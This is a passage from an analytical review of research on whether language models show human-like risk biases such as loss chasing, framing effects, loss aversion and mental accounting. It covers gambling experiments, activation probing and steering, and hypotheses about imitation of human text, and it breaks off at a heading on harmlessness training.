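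The results in the table may also have a less dramatic explanation. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model has $30 left and would have to bet all of it to continue, so stopping is understandable. A model that can change its bet can continue with $10. The rules that led to the most bankruptcies also had the lowest average bets, so Llama may have gone broke mainly because smaller bets let it keep playing a losing game. Continuing after a loss is loss chasing only if the model is trying to win the money back, which bankruptcy rates can't show.

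### Why the bets seem to rise

The change in bets from one round to the next is the most direct evidence of escalation. When models chose their bets, the share of the balance they staked rose by 58% after a single loss and by 28% after a single win. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss and could not rise after a win. Escalation has at least three possible causes: a shrinking balance, a target the model set for itself, and a mental account that is still open.

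The balance matters because the measure is a share of it. If a model stakes a fraction r of its money, loses, and then stakes the same number of dollars again, the share rises by

r / (1 − r)

When a model with a $100 balance loses a bet and then repeats it, the bet rises as a share of the balance even though its size hasn't changed. The rise is 11% for a $10 bet and 59% for a $37 bet, so fixed $10 bets are a poor baseline for models that make larger ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which is safer than describing a rise in it as a larger bet.

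A win has the opposite effect on the share because the balance grows, so the 28% rise needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that the average counts every decrease as zero. For example, a model might pick $10 or $20 at random and have so much money that a single bet hardly changes its balance. A quarter of the time it moves from $10 to $20, a rise of 100%. Another quarter of the time it moves from $20 to $10, which counts as no change. The average rise is 25% after both wins and losses, even though the model ignores the results. Separate averages for increases and decreases in dollars would show how much escalation remains without this effect.

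The experimental evidence for an effect of targets is clearer. In a second task, the same six models could take their money and leave, or choose among three gambles that each lost money on average. When the prompt told them to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximise the reward made no difference. Most of the rise came from the four closed models, whose average rate went from 24% to 48%. Gemma hardly changed, and Llama went from 7.0% to 10.8%.

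Many models also raised their targets during play. This happened in 25% to 37% of games with the instruction and almost none without it, counting only goals that the model stated outright.

A target can act as a reference point. If a model with $100 aims for $200, its present position counts as a $100 loss, and the value function favours gambling because it is convex for losses. But a model told to set a target and follow it also has a simpler reason to continue, because stopping early would disobey the instruction. The two explanations predict the same behaviour here. Targets also can't explain all of the risk-taking, because Llama went bankrupt much more often when it chose its own bets, even with prompts that didn't mention a target.

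The higher stakes after both wins and losses in the coin-flip table are consistent with an open mental account. If that is the cause, a player using house money should take extra risk only when ahead of the original $100, and should stake no more than the winnings. A player trying to break even should favour bets that could bring the balance back to exactly $100. Lee and colleagues did not sort the bets in this way, so their averages cannot distinguish an open account from the other causes.

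### Stated reasons and stated feelings

Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for phrases about recovering money. In five of the six models, these phrases were 5 to 18 percentage points more common after losses when the models chose their bets. In one response, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left and an instruction to set a target, wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game." This fits the break-even effect, although $100 may also have been a convenient round number.

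Other examples fit their labels badly. In one response listed under loss recovery, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned the temptation to raise its bets and then warned that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds". A keyword search counts this warning as evidence of chasing losses. Two of the three responses given as examples of the house-money effect come from models that had no winnings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote of "a strong cushion for future rounds" when it had $80, $20 less than it started with. Lee and colleagues note that no human checked whether the keyword rules identify the right passages.

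In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, March 2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. It could play up to 50 rounds per session and did not know the odds. In each response, it decided whether to play or stop and reported its emotional state, its strategy and a risk score from 0 to 100. Dubedy ran 150 sessions per persona, with 6,950 decisions in all.

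| Persona | Starting money | Instruction | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 | $6.74 |

Dubedy's results show that GPT-4.1 followed its assigned role. The prompts told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, and their starting balances differed by a factor of 200. Dubedy interprets the poor persona's long sessions as the risk-seeking that prospect theory predicts when people face losses, and stresses that nobody instructed the model to follow the theory. But the results would look much the same if the model had no reference point.

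The model's stated emotions are more informative. When the poor persona played a machine with a 35% chance of winning, the model labelled its emotion "cautious" and its strategy "risk-seeking" in the same response 302 times. Dubedy suggests that the model decides first and then adds an emotion that fits the story. If so, an agent's report that it feels cautious is weak evidence of how it will bet. The two labels do not strictly contradict each other, though, since someone can gamble and still keep the stakes low.

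Dubedy also finds a mismatch between risk scores and bets, because the poor persona bet less when its risk score was higher (a rank correlation of −0.41). This is a weaker example, since a careful player would also bet less when a game looks riskier. The risk score barely changed over the session, even on the machine that lost 65% of the time.

The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. Dubedy attributes this to a belief in lucky streaks, but the house-money effect would produce the same pattern. Betting a constant share of the balance would also explain part of the difference. A persona that always bet 5% would bet $25 from a balance of $500, and $27.50 after two $25 wins raised the balance to $550. The middle-income persona showed no sign of raising its bets to recover losses.

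### Reading a signal inside a model

Because models' explanations are unreliable, Lee and colleagues also looked inside models, as did Walsh and Barkett. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them through a series of layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is reliably higher for one kind of text than for another, the activations contain information that separates the two.

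Walsh and Barkett built such a probe for Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of scenarios, which differed in whether a result was open or settled. They averaged the activations at layer 18 for each kind of scenario and subtracted the "open" average from the "settled" one. The difference is a list of numbers that defines a direction from "open" towards "settled". They then measured how far the activations for new scenarios lay along this direction.

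The settled version scored higher, as it should, in 91% of 756 new pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 81% for 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment. For scenarios written by a different model, DeepSeek, it was 93% of 28 pairs in the original style but only 75% of 12 pairs that asked for a decision. Gemma's activations therefore distinguish open from settled results, although the probe may be detecting a broader difference between unfinished and finished matters.

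A signal can be readable without affecting what the model does. Across all the prompts, the wager was about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the signal. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amounts and other features of the prompts, this difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the size of the change in the signal did not predict the size of the change in the wager.

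### Changing the signal

Activation steering tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model answers, and check whether the answer changes. Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma 3 4B towards "settled" at four strengths and towards "open" at one, using 648 prompts that asked for a wager and a risk rating. At each strength, between 473 and 483 of the prompts gave answers that could be compared.

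The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, while the mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, even when the push was in the opposite direction. If the signal controlled the wager, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Walsh and Barkett conclude that Gemma represents the status of a result without relying on it when it bets.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. The push applied only at the last position in the text, so the model could still use information from earlier positions, including whether the result was settled. The push towards "open" was also fairly weak. On these betting prompts, the natural gap between settled and open versions averaged 137 on the probe's scale. If the steering strengths use the same scale, the push of 50 covered about a third of that gap.

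Walsh and Barkett also asked Gemma directly whether each result was on paper or realized, while steering it with a similar direction. A push of 100 one way raised the share of "realized" answers from 14% to 20%, and the same push the other way lowered it to 12%. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice. But if steering hardly changes these answers, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that wagers don't depend on whether a result is realized. Even without steering, Gemma answered the question correctly only 52% of the time, so it may not be able to use the information the probe detects.

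In both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues found an activation direction that affected how much the model bet. They first estimated how much each model usually staked at a given balance and stage of the game, then compared its activations in rounds where it staked much more than usual with those in rounds where it staked much less. Adding the resulting direction raised stakes in both models more than adding random directions of the same size. Removing it reduced the average stake from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama.

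| | *Representation Without Control* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Direction separates | Open from settled results | Unusually high from unusually low bets |
| Place of the change | One layer, last position | Six layers, every position |
| Effect on bets | No reliable change | Clear change in both models |

The two results are compatible because the directions represent different things. Walsh and Barkett derived theirs from a possible cause of betting, the status of an earlier result, and found no effect. Lee and colleagues derived theirs from the bets themselves, so it was much more likely to affect betting but cannot explain why a model bets high. Their direction could reflect a wish to recover losses, confidence about the next spin or a general preference for large numbers.

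The two studies also changed different numbers of layers. Lee and colleagues had no success changing a single layer, and they searched for the group of six layers with the strongest effect before running the main test on fresh samples. Walsh and Barkett tried only layer 18, so a wider search might have given a different result.

Lee and colleagues also tested a direction from a probe that predicted how aggressively the model would bet. The direction had no clear effect on its bets, and they conclude that reading risk and setting the bet depend on different directions. A result in their appendix weakens this claim. The original probe used features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate components. When they fitted the same kind of probe to Gemma's raw activations, its direction did change the bets, from 3.4% to 20.6% of the balance over the range they could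 use, although they did not test random directions for comparison. The first direction may therefore have failed because of the choice of features, and its failure does not show that probes in general find signals the model ignores.

Removing the direction that tracks the remaining balance raised Gemma's stakes by 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that this information normally leads it to bet less. In Llama, removing the direction made no clear difference.

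Neither study tested for a mental account the way Imas did with people. Every loss in the slot machine game stayed open until the game ended, and the scenarios about settled losses involved no play. An experimenter could combine the two by pausing the slot machine after a few rounds, moving the balance to a separate account in half of the games, and then offering every model the same amount to bet with. The balance, odds and history would be the same, so any difference in the next bet would have to come from closing the account.

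## How human text could produce these patterns

Language models learn from human writing, so imitation is the obvious explanation when their choices resemble people's. But "imitation" could mean at least four things, and each leads to different predictions.

| Hypothesis | What the model takes from text | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Published problems and their usual answers | The effect appears with the famous wording and fades when the content is new |
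| Copying | Reports of what people choose | The model follows whatever behaviour the reports describe, even if they call it a bias |
| Language | Associations between kinds of situation and kinds of choice | The effect changes with the subject while the numbers stay the same |
| Frequencies | How often amounts and probabilities occur | The effect appears without any text about choices and depends on the mix of numbers |

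A language model could show these patterns without feeling anything. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) raised this point after testing GPT-3.5. Psychologists often explain framing effects by loss aversion, but a program without feelings cannot dread a loss. It could still show framing effects if people's feelings leave consistent patterns in their language, because it could learn those patterns without the feelings. The same patterns might then cause part of the effect in people too.

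### Published problems and their usual answers

A model whose training text included the disease problem many times could give the human answers without any general sensitivity to gains and losses. The decision model Jev leaned towards the gamble under loss wording only in the original framing problem, which fits this explanation.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose tested recall more directly by giving gpt-oss-120B either the disease problem or a new version about a fictional logistics failure. The prompt either named the framing experiment or presented the problem as a routine task. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the rate of safe choices between gain and loss wording, with about 160 answers to each wording.

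| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| New scenario | 2 | 79 |

The famous problem produced no gap without the label, and with the label it produced a smaller gap than the new scenario did. The difference in size is only suggestive, because the comparison uses one scenario of each kind. If the model had simply retrieved the textbook answer, the famous problem should have produced a gap without the label and the larger gap with it. The model may instead have learned that people in framing experiments are generally supposed to gamble when the options are losses, and followed that pattern once the prompt named the experiment. The name may also have worked as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name, for example by calling a conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether it follows the label or the task.

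Adding one sentence could reverse the effect. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as skeptical and independent-minded, the gaps became −32 and −46 points. A contrarian character might defy the expected result, which again requires knowing that result.

Another result in the same study looks much more like recall. In the Asch experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B went along with the others 46% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable character. This fell to 4% when meaningless strings of symbols replaced the lines. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 97% to 86%. Two models can therefore reproduce the same result for different reasons, which a test using only the original wording would not reveal.

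### Reports of what people choose

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested copying by describing human behaviour in the prompt and then asking the model to choose. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024, and ran every prompt in 100 independent sessions per model.

Their first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with a fixed one-to-one exchange rate. The prompt stated that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, 109 to 111 and 407 to 413. In half of the sessions, the currencies swapped roles. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, so the lottery's only uncertainty was the currency.

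Both models favoured the currency that people liked. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the popular currency but not in the other. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, 17% still did, so copying became less common as it cost more. Yechiam and Tarabeih acknowledge that following the crowd is not necessarily illogical here, because people may have an unstated reason to prefer one currency.

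The second experiment removed that justification by reversing the amounts. People preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, as any sensible person would if the currencies were worth the same. These choices show only that people don't value a Tana at more than 12/11 of a Tenit. Yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always included the inference that people preferred Tenits.

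Yechiam and Tarabeih call this mimicry without understanding, but the prompt is also partly responsible. The examples came right after a statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and in every example people chose the same currency. A reader who took the examples as illustrations of that statement would draw the same conclusion as the models. Removing the statement would make the test much stronger.

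### Forty-three people or ten thousand

The third experiment again used coin flips with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss between $2 and $7. The prompt described a fictitious study in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking. In the loss-averse version, 60% refused to risk $5 and 75% refused to risk $6. In the gain-seeking version, 65% accepted the flip with a possible $6 loss. The study's stated sample size was either 10,583 or 43.

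| Model | Reported behaviour | λ, 10,583 people | λ, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Loss averse | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Loss averse | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Gain seeking | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The size of the study made no significant difference. The values for Qwen also show how literally it copied. By this method, someone who accepts a $3 loss but refuses a $4 one has a λ of 1.75, and someone who accepts a $6 loss but refuses a $7 one has a λ of 0.93. In the loss-averse study, half of the people accepted the $3 loss and 55% refused the $4 one. In the gain-seeking study, most accepted the $6 loss and most refused the $7 one. Qwen seems to have given the majority answer to each flip. This was easy because the prompt described the same six flips that Qwen then had to judge.

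GPT-4o moved only part of the way, and the report of gain-seeking people did not make it gain seeking. Its λ of 1.07 suggests that it still usually rejected the $6 flip, which has an expected value of zero.

Yechiam and Tarabeih treat the indifference to sample size as a failure of statistical reasoning, because a small group may not represent people in general. That criticism is only partly fair. If 75% of 43 people refuse a bet, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to show that most people would refuse it. The 60% refusal rate for the $5 loss is weaker evidence. More importantly, the model had to state its own choice, and even a perfect estimate of other people's choices would be no reason to refuse a favourable bet.

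### Reading about loss aversion

In the last experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses with conflicting findings on human loss aversion before asking them to choose. A control group received no research. For GPT-4o, they also supplied the full papers.

Before reading anything, GPT-4o had a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.09. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion, and 1.52 after it read the full paper. For the paper that found almost no loss aversion, λ was 1.04 after the abstract and 1.08 after the full text. Qwen's λ followed the same order but moved much less, from 1.05 after reading the lowest estimate to 1.17 after reading the highest. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after reading the lowest estimate as after reading the highest, while for Qwen the difference was only 9%.

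The models reproduced loss aversion even though the abstracts present it as a departure from rational choice. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by teaching models the biases it documents.

This conclusion is weaker because the prompt told the model to answer using "only" the information supplied, while the control group received no such instruction. A model that must decide about a bet using only a paper on how people bet has little basis for answering differently from those people. The rise from 1.09 to 1.79 therefore reflects both copying the paper and following the instruction. Adding the paper without the instruction would separate the two effects.

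Putting an abstract in a prompt is also only an analogue of training on it. The prompted abstract is the only document in the model's context when it answers, whereas in training it is one of an enormous number, some of which explain expected value or advise readers to resist loss aversion. Training on the abstract could therefore have a much smaller effect.

GPT-4o's result in the control group suggests that reading about loss aversion in training does not have the same effect as reading about it in a prompt. The estimate that λ is about 2 has appeared in textbooks, articles and popular books for decades, so GPT-4o had probably read it many times in training. If that had worked as it does in a prompt, λ should have been well above 1 in the control group. Instead it was 1.09, almost exactly the 1.1 that this method gives to a model that follows expected value and rejects a bet with an expected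 value of zero. Later training could have suppressed a bias learned from the text, but the experiment provides no evidence that there was one.

Even when the prompt reported human behaviour, whether the model copied it depended on how the questions were presented. When GPT-4o judged all six coin flips together, the reported behaviour affected its answers only where gains and losses were equal, so copying did not lower the expected payoff. The models of 2026 may copy less, or may more readily notice that a paper about people is little guide to what a model should do. These experiments did not test either possibility.

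### Stories about war, sport and careers

Under the language hypothesis, a model could learn from ordinary writing that some situations call for a gamble and others for caution, even without any text about experiments. For example, people write that desperate times call for desperate measures, and that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested this with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each scenario offered a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so every option had an expected value of half a point. The points stood for things like territory, market share or career advancement. Each model answered each version 25 times.

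The table pools the five models. As before, a positive gap is the usual human pattern.

| Scenario | Safe choices, gain / loss | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% / 8% | +81 |
| Border dispute | 68% / 25% | +42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% / 24% | +30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% / 25% | +15 |
| Business merger | 62% / 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% / 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% / 87% | −46 |

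A single value function cannot explain these results, because it would push choices in the same direction every time. A remembered rule such as "gamble when losing" cannot explain them either. Payne wrote the scenarios for the experiment, so the models could not have memorised them. Payne argues that the models have learned how people talk about each kind of situation.

However, the gain and loss versions differ in circumstances as well as wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is level with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who plays safe when 15 points behind will lose, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing the riskiest play. In the career scenario, the loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, where a guaranteed job is an understandable choice. The two largest gaps in the table may therefore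 reflect ordinary good sense about sport and employment.

This could also explain why the reasoning models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, reacted as strongly as the others, even though Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found such models largely insensitive to framing. The border and maritime scenarios are better evidence, since their options hardly differ between versions. But one version still describes a threat to the nation's territory, while the other describes an opportunity to gain territory.

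According to the two models that coded the explanations, about 80% of the answers about careers calculated expected values, more than for any other scenario. The gap there was still large. When every option has the same expected value, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one, so only the story is left to distinguish them.

### The same decisions without a story

Payne then removed the stories and gave the decisions to GPT-4o and o3 in mathematical notation. The gain version started at a reference point of zero, and the loss version started below it. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, o3 did so in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. Payne concludes that framing effects disappear when the language is removed.

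The prompt had practically guaranteed this result. It included the formula

V(Δ) = Δ

where Δ is the change in points and V is its value. It then asked for the action with the highest expected V. This is a value function with no curve and no loss aversion, so the starting position could not affect the correct answer. Under the 1992 value function, the sure half point would be worth 0.54 and an even chance of one point only 0.50. The models showed that they could apply the formula they received. To test the role of language, the prompt would have to remove the story without specifying how to value the outcomes.

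A second version is more informative because it required the models to choose one of the tied options. Both models chose the certain half point in every valid answer, whether they started at zero or below it. o3 described this as a natural way to break the tie. Nothing in the prompt favoured certainty, and the same tendency appears in the coin flips that push fitted values of λ slightly above 1.

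Language could also pull a model away from the human pattern. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* points out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across many languages, although bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. A model that learned about feelings from word use could therefore give gains more weight than losses, which would explain why most of the models rated gains more intensely. This explanation is untested because nobody compared the ratings with the language of a particular training set.

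### Values from the frequency of numbers

The frequency hypothesis began as a theory about people. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, proposed that people have no fixed internal scale for money. They compare an amount with a few others that come to mind, and its value is the share of those that it beats:

r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of amounts, including the one being valued, and R is that amount's rank, counting up from the smallest. Suppose you remember gains of $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50. A gain of $12 is larger than two of the five, so its value is 2/5. A gain of $24 is larger than three of them, so doubling the money raises the value by only half, to 3/5.

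The value function then curves because small amounts are more common than large ones. As a total grows, each extra pound takes it past fewer remembered amounts. Stewart and colleagues checked how common different amounts are using a year of payments into and out of accounts at a leading British bank. Payments in both directions followed a power law, with many small payments and few large ones.

Loss aversion has a similar explanation. People receive a salary in one sum and spend it in many small ones, so small losses are more common than small gains. If the losses you remember are $2, $4, $8, $11 and $30, a $12 loss is larger than four of the five. If a $12 gain is larger than only two of the five gains you remember, and you weigh amounts by these rankings, the loss has twice the weight of the gain.

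The difference was much smaller in the bank data, where the fitted exponents were −0.93 for money coming in and −0.96 for money going out. If both curves applied exactly between £1 and £10,000, a £50 payment would have a relative rank of 0.35 among gains and 0.38 among losses, implying a λ of about 1.09 at that amount. This is only an illustration, because the real distributions need not share those limits, but it shows that the theory does not depend on a λ of 2.

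For probabilities, Stewart and colleagues took 71 phrases such as "highly unlikely", asked 40 people what probability each one meant, and counted how often each occurred in a collection of 100 million English words. Phrases for very small and very large probabilities were far more common than phrases for moderate ones. Ranking the phrases reproduced the distortion in prospect theory's decision weights. A model that learns from ordinary text is exposed to the same uneven mix of phrases.

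### Changing the range of amounts

In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014), people accepted or refused coin flips whose gains and losses were drawn from different ranges. If people compared each amount only with other amounts in the experiment, the loss aversion coefficient λ would equal the largest gain divided by the largest loss.

| Largest gain | Largest loss | λ from rank alone | Median λ |
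|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 2 | 1.79 |
| $20 | $20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $40 | $40 | 1 | 1.02 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

These figures come from the first experiment, and a repeat with new participants gave similar ones. Both times the effect was in the predicted direction, but the reversal was weaker than it would be if only ranks mattered. In a later experiment with losses up to $60 and gains up to only $20, λ was 1.01 instead of falling below 1. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people also compare the amounts with those they remember from everyday life, which could raise λ. The same design would suit language models, since an experimenter can control which amounts appear in the prompt.

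The theory fits one set of existing ratings poorly. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated 20 gains in a single list, half of them £2 or less. If the models had judged each gain by its rank in the list, £2 would have received nearly half the rating of the largest gain, £12. On the fitted curves it received less than a fifth, close to the ratio of the two amounts (one sixth). The models apparently scaled their ratings to the amounts rather than to their ranks. Frequencies in the training text could still explain the steep curves when each amount appeared alone.

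### A model that knows only sums

*Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether training on numbers alone is enough to produce these patterns. It uses a small model, Arithmetic-GPT, with about 10 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3 70B. The training data consisted of a million calculations of the kind needed to work out expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, and included no sentences or human choices.

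One version of the model was trained on realistic numbers, with probabilities that followed the frequencies of English probability phrases and amounts that followed a power law with an exponent of −0.945, based on the bank data. Another was trained on numbers spread evenly over the same range. Further versions were trained on data in which half of the answers had the wrong sign, so they could not learn to do the sums properly.

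After training, Zhu and colleagues gave the model the expected-value calculations for about 13,000 gambling problems that people had answered. They extracted the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the model, and used them in a regression to predict the share of people who chose each option. Each score measures how much of the variation in human choices a method explained. The last column gives the scores on problems held out from the fitting, where Zhu and colleagues report those scores.

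| Source of the prediction | Fitted problems | Held-back problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, unreliable signs | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings from text | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% | |
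| Prospect theory | 51.5% | |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The columns use different fitting methods and scores, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. A model trained only on arithmetic provided better information about human choices than prospect theory did, and slightly better information than a far larger model trained on a vast amount of text.

Arithmetic-GPT makes no choices itself, so this result does not show that it chooses as people do. The regression learns from human answers which parts of the embeddings to use, and it can draw on up to 960 numbers per problem, whereas prospect theory has a handful of parameters. A model's embeddings can contain information that predicts human behaviour even when the model behaves quite differently. Llama 3 70B's embeddings explained 66.2% of the variation in human choices, but its own choices explained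 only 14.2%.

The scores also give little support to the frequency hypothesis. Realistic numbers improved the score by only 1.5 percentage points on the fitted problems and 1.3 on the held-back problems, where reliable signs improved it by about 19. So learning to calculate expected values contributed much more than the mixture of numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the human gambles may have covered too narrow a range to reveal a larger difference.

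The shape of the embeddings provides better support. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the embeddings to one dimension, the model trained on realistic numbers had a value curve that flattened for large amounts and was steeper for losses, with a λ of 1.4. The other training sets gave less human-like curves. But the amounts in the realistic sums came from the same distribution whether they were added or subtracted. The sums had no surplus of small losses like the one in the bank accounts, so the λ of 1.4 probably has some other cause, such as the way the model represents a minus sign.

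### What survives low loss aversion

The newer models that follow expected value closely show little loss aversion, with a λ only slightly above 1. Models from 2024 and 2025 also sell losing investments more readily than winning ones, which is the reverse of the disposition effect. If models imitate human text, we still need to explain why they did not learn these two biases, which are among the best known in economics.

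Simple copying cannot explain these patterns. Human text contains many reports of loss aversion and of investors who hold on to losing investments, so a model that generally copied reported human behaviour should show both. A model may still follow a description of human behaviour when the prompt includes one. Recall may explain some answers to famous problems, but it cannot explain framing effects in scenarios that an experimenter has just written.

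The frequency hypothesis is compatible with a λ near 1, since the bank data imply only a slight asymmetry. But it lacks positive evidence, because nobody has yet shown that changing the numbers in a full-sized language model's training text changes its choices.

Associations in language fit the overall pattern best, because they allow the same model to be cautious in one situation and bold in another. They also fit the difference between the tests. In a coin flip with stated odds, a capable model can calculate which option is better, so what it has learned about gambling hardly matters. The wording has more influence when the options tie or when a user asks for advice without giving payoffs. A low λ may therefore show only that the model can calculate which option is better.

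The weakness of this hypothesis is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Payne attributes the caution in the merger scenario to the prudent language of business, but could just as easily have attributed boldness to the language of competition. A convincing test would first measure how often writers approve of risk in each kind of situation, then use those figures to predict the direction of the framing effect.

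All four hypotheses also imply that a base model should show the patterns before any later training. The base model Llama 3.1 405B showed an asymmetry between gains and losses in its ratings, but it favoured gains.

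## What later training adds or removes

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same problems may not show whether later training adds a bias. A base model has not learned to answer questions, so its answers are often close to random, which gives a bias score near zero. If the score rises after post-training, the model may have acquired the bias, or it may only have started to answer coherently.

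Post-training can make a model's choices much more coherent. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a range of utility functions to models' choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 70% of the choices of the base model Llama 3.1 8B and 94% of those of its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. The tuned versions also responded more to instructions about risk. On a 13-question investor questionnaire, switching from a cautious prompt to an aggressive one raised base Llama's risk score by 10 points and tuned Llama's by 27. With a neutral prompt, tuning lowered the score by only about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. In these models, post-training changed coherence and responsiveness to instructions more than it changed the attitude to risk.

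Better designs hold part of the training fixed. Researchers can swap the tuning data between two base models, train one model further and test it before and after, or test the copies a developer saved at each stage.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, separately on two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, while Flan collects short answers to more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the tests by Malberg and colleagues. If biases come from the tuning data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if biases come from the base model, models with the same base should.

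The base model mattered more than the tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues represented each trained model as a list of 32 scores and measured the distance between lists. On average, models built on different base models were 12% further apart than models built on the same one, while different tuning data made models only 4% further apart than the same data did. Both differences are small, so neither factor separates the models cleanly. Six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

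Most of the 32 biases are unrelated to money, and the scores for individual biases show a less clear pattern. The table gives three-run averages for the biases closest to prospect theory and mental accounting, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive scores are human-like. The last two columns show the versions that the original developers tuned.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Original OLMo (Tulu-2) | Original T5 (Flan) |
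|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Disposition effect | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.58 |

In the first four columns, framing varies with the base model, but loss aversion varies with the tuning data. All six runs with Tulu-2 had a higher loss aversion score than any run with Flan. This exception does not hold up, because the original OLMo also learned from Tulu-2 and shows no loss aversion. The framing result has the same weakness, since the original T5 scores higher on framing than the original OLMo. Only the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes, keeps the same order throughout, and Itzhak and colleagues chose it because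 the two original models differed on it.

The retrained models may differ from the originals because of the training method. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA could preserve more of the base model than full training does. The Llama and Mistral results count against this explanation for the overall pattern, because those models' developers had trained all the weights.

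Differences between the base models also can't be attributed to human text alone. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. All the models are small and were released by early 2024. The swapped data trained them only on examples, so the results can't show what human feedback or reinforcement learning would have changed.

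### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

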